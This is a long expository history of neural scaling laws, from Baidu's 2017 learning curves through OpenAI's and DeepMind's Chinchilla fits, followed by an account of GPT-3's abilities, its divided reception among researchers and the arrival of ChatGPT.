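GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest of OpenAI's four WebText models. By the time OpenAI published its results on GPT-3, its researchers had a scaling law for how much the extra scale should lower the loss. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its size, its amount of training text or its training compute.

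Finding one takes many small models and a chart with logarithmic axes. Suppose a team trains models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters on plenty of text and measures losses of 4.00, 3.18 and 2.52. The gains are shrinking, from 0.82 to 0.66. But each loss is about 79% of the one before, so on logarithmic axes the three points lie on a straight line. Extending the line by another factor of ten gives a loss of 2.00 for a model with a billion parameters, which the team has not trained yet. The line is a power law,

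L = (k / x)^α, or equivalently log L = α log k − α log x,

where x is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The exponent α sets the steepness of the line. Here it is 0.1, because 10^−0.1 is 0.79.

The line has to flatten eventually because text is never fully predictable. Some researchers therefore add a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can remove. When losses are far above that constant, the formula fits about equally well with or without it, so it is hard to predict from small models where the line will begin to flatten.

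### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, drew such lines for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, used about 50 years of processor time. For each task they took recent, successful network designs and divided the training data into portions, each about twice as large as the last. They searched for the model size that did best on each portion and plotted its error on data kept out of training. Past a minimum amount of data, error on every task fell as a power law of the amount of training data.

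| Task | Exponent | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 | 86% |
| Language modelling, by character | 0.094 | 81% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 49% |
| Common theoretical prediction | 0.5 | 32% |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, language models improved very slowly with extra data. At an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text, whereas theory suggested that four times as much text would be enough. Hestness and colleagues had no explanation for the low exponents.

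They also found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two kinds of recurrent network, one of them tested at two depths, had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Where this pattern holds, engineers can save computation by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the better one to stay ahead on large ones. It does not hold for every pair of methods. Neural translation, for example, overtook phrase-based translation as the training text grew.

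With the largest datasets, measured errors tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and adjusting the training settings usually closed much of the gap. They recommended that engineers treat any departure from the line as a possible fault in the model or the data. This advice is useful, but it makes the law harder to refute, because a team that keeps tuning until its points reach the line will tend to confirm it.

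The law had some precedent in earlier work. Hestness and colleagues re-examined Banko and Brill's 2001 grammar-checking experiment and judged that its errors had also followed a power law.

### Changing the data and the model together

The Baidu curves relate error to the amount of data, with a new search for the best model size at each point. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted a single formula that would cover any combination of the two. Its core is

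error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c,

where n is the amount of training data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term. With a fixed dataset, the error therefore falls towards a floor that the data sets, and further enlargement is wasted. The same happens the other way round when the data grows and the model does not. A researcher who had increased only one of them could easily have concluded that scale had stopped helping.

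Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six collections of images and three of text. In one test, they fitted it only to models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the errors of the larger ones. The average relative error of the predictions was under 5% on both a standard image collection and WikiText-103. The experiments were small even for 2019. The largest text collection had 100 million words, and the largest language model had 41 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2.

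### OpenAI's laws for transformers

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published similar measurements for transformers trained on an enlarged version of WebText, a collection of text from the web. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection of about 23 billion. They did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, because models of different depths fell on a single line only when those were excluded.

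They fitted one law for each of three limits on a model. Each applies when the other two are not holding the model back.

| Limit | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Training compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The large constants in the laws depend on how a program divides text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

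The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and the size trend over six, with no sign of flattening at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape of GPT-2. The basic design still mattered, since recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web pages fell with loss on WebText, staying a roughly constant amount above it, so the larger models were learning more than patterns specific to WebText.

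Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a given amount of compute, C, between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. A team with ten times as much compute should therefore make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," since large models needed fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss. It seemed best to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

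These laws contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. If the training text grows as slowly as the team advised, the data law allows the loss to fall only as C^−0.03, where C is compute, while the compute law predicts C^−0.05. Beyond some budget, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The team placed this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the compute and parameter figures could each be ten times too high or too low. They conjectured that a transformer at that point would have learned all the reliable information in text.

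### Extrapolating to GPT-3

The next test came four months later, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest is GPT-3. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted early on that a giant language model would keep improving, and the team used scaling laws to choose the size of the model and its dataset.

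The paper's curve for loss against compute, in petaflop/s-days, is

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.57 / 3,640^0.048, or about 1.73. Ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, lowering it by about 10% to 1.55. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would represent the same uncertainty, would fall from 5.7 to 4.7. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute, if the curve continued that far.

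Brown and colleagues found that the power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. The formula published in January gives a prediction error of 1.76 for GPT-3's training compute, close to the value on the later curve, although the training text had changed. This is strong evidence that prediction error would keep falling, because the team had stated the relation in advance, from models at most a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and the result could have contradicted it.

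Losses can be compared only when they are in the same units and measured on the same text. These losses use natural logarithms, and 1.73 in those units is 2.50 in bits, so comparing a figure in bits with one in natural units can suggest an improvement that did not happen. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can be compared on the Penn Treebank, which was unlikely to be in their training text because it predates the modern internet. GPT-2's perplexity there was 35.8 and GPT-3's was 20.5, which correspond to losses of 3.58 and 3.02, a reduction of about 16%.

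*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports similar power laws outside language, in models of images, video and mathematics, once a constant for the unpredictable part of each kind of data is subtracted from the prediction error.

### Why a smaller model won

Other companies also used most of their additional compute to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that models like these were much too large for the compute used to train them.

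DeepMind's researchers traced OpenAI's preference for larger models partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate on a schedule, and a model does best when the schedule ends as training does. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length, about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses from the middle of these runs to estimate the results of shorter ones. The learning rate is still high partway through a run, so the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there.

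Short training runs therefore looked less effective than they were. With a small budget, this made training a smaller model for longer seem better. With larger budgets, the runs came closer to the end of the schedule and the distortion faded. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really does. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

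For "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. They then estimated the best way to split compute between model size and training data, using three methods. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that plotting loss against size gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses.

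| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

According to the new estimates, a team with ten times as much compute should make both the model and the training text about three times larger. A small direct test compared two models trained with 10²¹ operations each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the new method recommended, beat the one with 4.7 billion, close to what OpenAI's method recommended.

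The fitted formula has the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2019:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term, for model size, is about 0.05 and the third, for the amount of text, is about 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same compute. The second term rises to 0.08 and the third falls to 0.16, which lowers the total loss from 1.99 to 1.94. The constant of 1.69 is close to GPT-3's loss of 1.73, but the two models used different text and different tokens, so the similarity doesn't show that GPT-3 had almost reached the limit.

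Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model and called it Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large, varied test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter model on nearly all the tests they shared. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

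Besides adopting the new split, DeepMind changed the method of updating Chinchilla's parameters and stored them more precisely, and in small trials these changes helped on their own. With only two comparable runs at full scale, it is hard to say how much of Chinchilla's lead came from the split. The direct test used the same training settings for both models, so it is better evidence on that point, though at a much smaller scale.

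The correction left intact the finding that loss falls predictably with compute, but it showed that a scaling law describes the results of a particular way of training, and that a better way can produce a lower loss for the same compute. It also largely removed the contradiction in OpenAI's laws. If text grows as C^0.5, loss falls as C^−0.048 under OpenAI's data law, almost as fast as under its compute law. The supposed limit near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3, probably resulted from the advice to use so little text.

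Engineers summarised the new advice as 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. The 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects to run a model many millions of times may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

### How much a fitted law depends on the method

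Two teams had fitted lines to results from similar models and given very different advice. Later researchers found that the length of the learning-rate schedule explained only part of the disagreement. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (*(Mis)Fitting*, 2025) report that one group reproduced both results by changing how the learning rate rose and fell, which parameters it counted and a few other training settings.

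*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes an attempt to recover the experimental data behind DeepMind's formula from the published charts and fit the formula again. The new constants differed substantially from DeepMind's, which fit the recovered data poorly, so the worked figures for Gopher and Chinchilla are only approximate. The advice to enlarge models and training text together has held up better than the constants, and *Agentic Large Language Models* considers it reproduced and robust.

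Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that they often left out details needed to check a scaling law. Forty-five of the papers fitted a law, but only 28 described how they did it, and only 19 provided their analysis code. Most did not meaningfully test their law. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Researchers also disagreed about how far beyond the data a law can be trusted.

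They then fitted their own laws to three sets of results, changing one choice at a time. Every choice they tried affected the answer. Leaving out their largest models, for example, considerably shifted the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. For large budgets, the estimated best ratio was below 18 when they used only models with no more than 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. When they started the search for the law's constants at DeepMind's published values, it ended almost exactly where it began, although a wider search of the same data found a better fit elsewhere.

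These results undermine advice about the best model size more than they undermine forecasts of loss. Near the best size, large changes in size barely affect the loss. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A small measurement error can therefore shift the estimated best size a lot while hardly changing the forecast loss. This is also why the loss forecast for GPT-3 could succeed even though the advice on how to divide its compute was wrong.

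In 2020, even the better-supported forecasts had no theory behind them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without a theory, they could not easily tell when their laws would stop being reliable.

### Average loss and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss from its training budget. Forecasting when models will reach a given loss also requires guessing how quickly budgets will grow and how quickly hardware and training methods will improve. A forecast loss of 1.55 doesn't show which of the model's predictions will get better.

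Nobody could have predicted from their losses how Chinchilla and Gopher would compare on individual subjects. Chinchilla had the lower loss, and on the harder of two sets of school reading questions it scored 82.3% to Gopher's 71.6%. It also did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, but worse on formal logic, college mathematics, econometrics and questions about moral scenarios.

Kaplan and colleagues had raised the problem in January 2020. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which technologies are driving the growth, and suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. The GPT-3 results made loss seem a fairly good guide to ability overall, since scores on most of the tests Brown and colleagues tried improved as loss fell, though at very different rates.

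One way to forecast abilities was to fit a second curve, relating loss to benchmark scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, plots the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against their loss, extends the trend, and uses OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much compute each further reduction in loss would take. OpenAI had tested the relation between compute and loss over many orders of magnitude, but the relation between loss and benchmark scores rested on the eight GPT-3 models.

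## GPT-3 and ChatGPT: new abilities and a divided reception, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models differed mainly in size, which made them the best evidence available in 2020 about which abilities came with a lower loss. Brown and colleagues ran each model on dozens of tests without fine-tuning it for any of them. The largest has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words. It has the same design as GPT-2, except that every other layer uses a form of attention that requires less computation.

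GPT-3's training text was much broader than GPT-2's. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled well-edited text. They added a larger version of WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. They gave the sources they considered best more weight than their size warranted, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93% of the words were English.

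### Learning from the prompt

Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas a person can pick up most language tasks from a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how far a language model could do the same.

So they tested each GPT-3 model in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100. One of the tasks was to restore words whose first few letters the researchers had moved to the end. A short few-shot prompt for it would look like this:

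```
dowwin = window
rdenga = garden
nterwi = winter
ketmar =
```

The right continuation is "market". With only an instruction, GPT-3 solved 3.7% of these puzzles. One example raised that to 21.7%, and a hundred raised it to about 38%.

In most of machine learning, learning means changing a network's parameters. When GPT-3 learns from examples in a prompt, its parameters stay fixed. The examples affect the answer only because attention lets the calculation for the last line draw on everything earlier in the prompt, and the model retains nothing from them for the next prompt. No one set out to train GPT-3 to learn from examples. It had learned to continue web pages and books, many of which contain lists, tables and exercises where the earlier entries help to predict the next one.

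Brown and colleagues called this "in-context learning" or "meta-learning". They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw during training, and guessed that this varies by task. GPT-3 may learn to solve artificial word puzzles from the prompt, since these probably rarely appear on web pages. But it must have learned to translate French during pretraining, because 64 sentences are too few to learn a language from.

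### What size changed

The table gives few-shot scores on three tasks. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | TriviaQA | Romanian to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 7.0% | 1.3 |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 16.3% | 20.7 |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 26.5% | 25.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 32.1% | 29.2 |
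| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 42.3% | 33.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 51.6% | 34.8 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 57.5% | 37.0 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 71.2% | 39.5 |

Quiz scores rose with each increase in GPT-3's model size. The second-smallest model already reached more than half of the largest model's translation score. Accuracy on addition stayed below 12% through a fiftyfold increase in size, then rose to 100% over the next two model sizes. The number of examples in the prompt also affected accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of the sums right with one example but only 55.5% with fifty.

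The largest model also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 of them. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the 68.0% scored by a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. It answered 29.9% of the search queries on which GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, still well behind the 44.5% of the system with documents. The French-to-English score rose from GPT-2's 11.5 BLEU to 39.2, and the English-to-French score rose from 5 to 32.6. GPT-3's larger size was only one reason for the better translations. OpenAI had also left other languages in its training text, after removing them from GPT-2's.

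LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, had become a small test case for scaling. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling the size of the largest models improved the record by only 1.5 percentage points, and argued that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples in the prompt. It reached 86.4% when the prompt included fill-in-the-blank examples, which make clear that the answer is a single word. The same prompts lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

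Increasing model size hardly improved performance on some tasks. GPT-3 scored 49.4% at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no better than guessing. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models scored at about chance level and the largest did only somewhat better. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and in longer texts it repeated and contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have trouble comparing sentences because it reads only from left to right. They also suspected that next-token prediction would eventually reach its limits, and suggested adding images or training on human judgements.

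The researchers had meant to remove all test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They rescored GPT-3 on the questions that did not overlap with this text and found little difference on most tests. They marked two sets of results as doubtful, including those for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, 132 of which had been in the training text.

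### A disappointing paper

OpenAI posted the paper on 28 May 2020, without a blog post or a press campaign. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed remarkably little interest, and most of the public comment was dismissive. This was understandable, because outsiders could not yet use the model and could judge it only by its scores, which were mostly lower than the records of fine-tuned systems. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best system and 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT about 500 times smaller. To someone who judged models by leaderboard rank, GPT-3 was a mid-ranking system that had cost perhaps $5 million to train.

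nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked in language processing and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, made the case in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He admired GPT-2, which he thought had shown people what large transformers could do. GPT-3 made the same point again with a bigger number, after other teams had already reached 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. As a practical method, prompting did not impress him either. In his experience, a few days spent preparing labelled examples gave better results than anything he could do without them.

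He did think that learning from a prompt might be important, and complained that the paper barely examined it. On SuperGLUE, scores rose with the first example and then hardly changed. In the experiment he found most remarkable, GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and used the word in a sentence. Developmental linguists give children similar tasks, but Brown and colleagues had tried theirs only a handful of times and computed no score.

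His sharpest criticism concerned arithmetic. The prompts contained fifty correct sums, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should not need fifty examples to recognize that "+" means plus. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general ability to reason about unfamiliar formal systems, which would be astonishing in a language model. He proposed testing this with made-up arithmetic, in which the symbols have new meanings. A model with that general ability should do roughly as well on made-up arithmetic as on real sums.

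In a longer draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which he signed "nost", he argued that few-shot scores reflect both whether a model can do a task and whether it can tell which task the prompt calls for. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score exaggerates the growth in ability. He cited experiments on translation from French by another pseudonymous writer, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. Apparently the model could already translate, and the examples showed it that a translation was wanted.

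In his view, the main effect of scale was to "de-noise" abilities that small models already had. He based this partly on reading tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and partly on how training works. The loss penalises bad predictions heavily, so a growing network gains most by improving where it is worst. It should become passable at everything early, then improve gradually. He thought larger models stayed sensible for longer but then failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital.

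nostalgebraist applied this to one of the best-known GPT-3 results. Brown and colleagues had asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, and they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He took such figures to mean that most of the articles were passable and a few were absurd. The published details fit this poorly, since even the article that readers found easiest to identify fooled 39% of them. But the experiment used only 25 articles of about 200 words each, so it was unlikely to catch the rare breakdowns he had in mind.

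### Curves that did not bend

Gwern Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that recent models with around ten billion parameters had led him to think that further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion. GPT-3 passed that point with no visible change in the trend. He also saw plenty of room for improvement, because OpenAI had used an old design, a simple training method and clumsy prompts.

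He considered in-context learning the more important surprise. He thought GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks and GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks, although nobody had designed it to. He thought standard benchmarks largely missed this, and suggested reading samples instead. By his count, he had to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth keeping, but only about five GPT-3 poems. nostalgebraist objected that this ratio does not show why the other four GPT-3 poems are bad. A student who gets half of a maths test wrong probably does not know that half of the material, but a language model might know all of it and be imitating a poor student.

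Gwern overstated the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in natural units. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was roughly a quarter, and even that compares losses on different texts. The correction helps his argument, because he expected a thousand times more compute to reduce the loss by nearly 30%, which is at least as large as the corrected fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

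### Trying it by hand

Opinions shifted when OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the model to that July rather than to the paper, which appeared two months earlier. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he tried GPT-3 on his recent students' dissertation topics. It seemed to him that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he called the experience a "career-existential crisis".

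Christopher Potts set out to show his research group at Stanford, through an informal test, that GPT-3 was a party trick. He expected it to fail logic questions because he thought it had only memorised the things that impressed people. After repeated attempts, he had to tell the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

Others who used GPT-3 saw both its abilities and its faults. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, remembers GPT-2's commonsense knowledge as close to worthless and GPT-3's as about two-thirds good. Nazneen Rajani found it mind-boggling that three or four lines of ordinary English could teach GPT-3 a new task, but when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote, it answered no.

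Some researchers objected to studying GPT-3 at all. OpenAI had not released the model, people outside the company paid for access, and nobody could reproduce the training. Anna Rogers gave up plans for another benchmark because it would have amounted to "product testing for free". Sam Bowman recalls that for a while researchers in the field frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3, and that they saw the industrial teams working on scale as outsiders.

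By early 2021 the mood had changed, at least among people who followed such models closely. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from greater size and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

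### Which claims held up

nostalgebraist was wrong about prompting as a practical method, as he later acknowledged. He had assumed that nobody would work that way and that OpenAI meant the few-shot results as a demonstration. OpenAI's decision to sell access to a model that customers controlled through ordinary text "blindsided" him. He also withdrew his remark that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable, since it was worth knowing what happens after such a large increase in size.

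He was right that the published scores were an unreliable measure of what GPT-3 could do. One user closed half the gap to the best system on the test of word meanings just by rewriting the prompt. The result also counted against him, because he had listed that test among those where scores had levelled off and prompting seemed unlikely to catch up. In March 2021 researchers found that tuning prompts automatically made GPT models about as good on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. This supports his claim that fairly small models already had much of the ability.

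His own draft ended up including evidence against his claim that abilities grow only gradually. He had mostly blamed noise when a commenter called dxu pointed in 2020 to eight tests on which scores stayed flat for several model sizes and then jumped. When he published the draft in November 2021, he added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests whose organisers had shown early results that May. Two of the four tasks they presented improved smoothly as models grew, and the other two improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

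The prediction that has proved most wrong is that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and achieve little with the ability they had. By May 2022, Gwern could point to programs based on language models that had solved competitive programming problems and one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have gone much further since, partly because of additional kinds of training, so their success does not show what size alone would have achieved.

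Gwern was right that the scaling curves would continue, and two years after GPT-3 his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that they had not bent. However, he overstated the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, as did *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, which calls few-shot learning mostly absent in GPT-2. The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, went from 19.7% to 32.1% on TriviaQA when its prompt contained examples, a larger gain than the biggest model made. The contrast he described is much clearer on unfamiliar puzzles. Given a hundred examples of removing stray punctuation from a word, the 1.3-billion-parameter model succeeded 4% of the time, the 13-billion one 27% and the largest 67%.

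### An octopus and a parrot

In 2020, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language can never learn its meaning, an objection that no benchmark score could answer. Bender was tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand language, and the two hoped their paper would end the dispute. They imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that observes the messages people send and learns to reproduce their patterns fluently. The octopus knows nothing of life on land, so it would still not understand what the messages are about, and they argued that the model is in the same position.

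GPT-3's results were mixed on this point. It was confused about cheese in the fridge, as one would expect the octopus to be. But it also scored 82.8% on a set of questions about everyday physics, beating the previous record of 79.4%, although its training text included some of the web pages that the question writers had used. Brown and colleagues listed the lack of contact with the physical world among the model's limitations.

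Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, wrote a paper-length rebuttal. He tried to present her argument fairly and had her correct his misunderstandings in a draft, though he describes the result as "eviscerating" if one reads between the lines. Gwern answers this kind of objection by arguing that writing contains many traces of the world. If a model's predictions assume that ice cream melts in a freezer, it will predict some sentences badly, so training pushes it towards the truth. He adds that any successful explanation of intelligence has to build it from parts that are not intelligent, so saying that a model "just" predicts words is not a refutation.

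The two sides disagree about whether those traces are enough. Bender and Koller held that no amount of text can, in principle, supply meaning. Gwern thinks the answer depends on how well a model predicts, though he concedes that he never found the argument for this convincing until he saw that large models worked. Someone who accepts the octopus argument can still agree that a larger model will score higher on every test, and attribute the higher scores to better mimicry.

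Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, and others in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" (2021). Gebru had seen colleagues push to build a model bigger than OpenAI's and had asked Bender whether anyone had written about the possible downsides. The parrot in the title stands for a language model that produces likely sequences of words without knowing what they mean, as in the octopus argument. The dangers are separate from that argument and include the money and energy that training consumes, the prejudices a model picks up from web text and the languages it neglects.

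These warnings do not depend on the claim that language models are parrots, because a model that understood every word could still be wasteful and bigoted. Rajani's question about women's votes and the 93% share of English in GPT-3's training text both support the warnings. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India credits the period with making the field worry about its neglect of all but the world's top five languages. But the warnings are about whether anyone should build larger models, and they give no reason to expect such models to stop improving.

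People who agreed with one half of the paper were often assumed to support the other half too. Bali disliked how the whole field split for or against the paper, and left Twitter because of the stress. R. Thomas McCoy remembers the question as whether one was "pro- or anti-LLM" (large language model). Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, saw academics she looked up to on opposite sides and did not know which side to join. By the summer of 2022, researchers were surveying one another to find out what the field thought.

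### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use on a web page, on 30 November 2022. It was based on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems language researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". At a major conference about a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last one.

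People's work changed quickly. Rajani's manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told her that the company had dismissed some researchers and that the rest would work on training large models. Doctoral students formed support groups, and Liam Dugan saw older students abandon dissertation topics because they no longer offered any intellectual work beyond applying a language model. At Princeton, a student showed Christiane Fellbaum a paper with her name on it and asked her about it. She skimmed it and thought it looked like her own work, until he burst out laughing and told her ChatGPT had written it.

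Callison-Burch had not predicted ChatGPT either, but he was prepared because he had gone through the same experience with GPT-3 two years earlier. Dugan had shown people GPT-3 on his laptop and seen their amazement, but as late as the summer of 2022 he dismissed colleagues who believed that scale would lead to general intelligence. People who had never tried GPT-3, or had only read its scores, saw more than two years of progress all at once when ChatGPT came out.

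It had been easy to underrate GPT-3, even after trying it. A model that only continues text has to infer from the prompt what kind of text to produce. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They got it to write articles by first putting three complete articles in the prompt. A newcomer who typed a question and got a strange answer could reasonably conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to answer it. Training on instructions removed much of this ambiguity, so people who had never heard of prompting could see what the model could do. Tal Linzen of New York University says that five or ten years earlier he would never have expected a language model to do something just because someone typed an instruction.

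Most people had also formed their idea of language technology from free products. In May 2022 Gwern complained that they were still judging the field by old samples from Google Translate and by YouTube captions from the cheapest possible model. He thought the gap between the best AI and the AI people used was the largest in a long time. He predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this his most important mistake. He thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised that a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would become so popular.

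Despite the excitement, the models were still unreliable. In late 2023 Choi reported that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- and four-digit numbers. Some readers reacted angrily, and people who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. Rogers was never worried about the future of her field, because she did not think anyone had solved language.

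ChatGPT led the large companies to set aside the caution that Gwern had expected to last. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to merge and build a competitor, which became Gemini.

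## Who had anticipated the result

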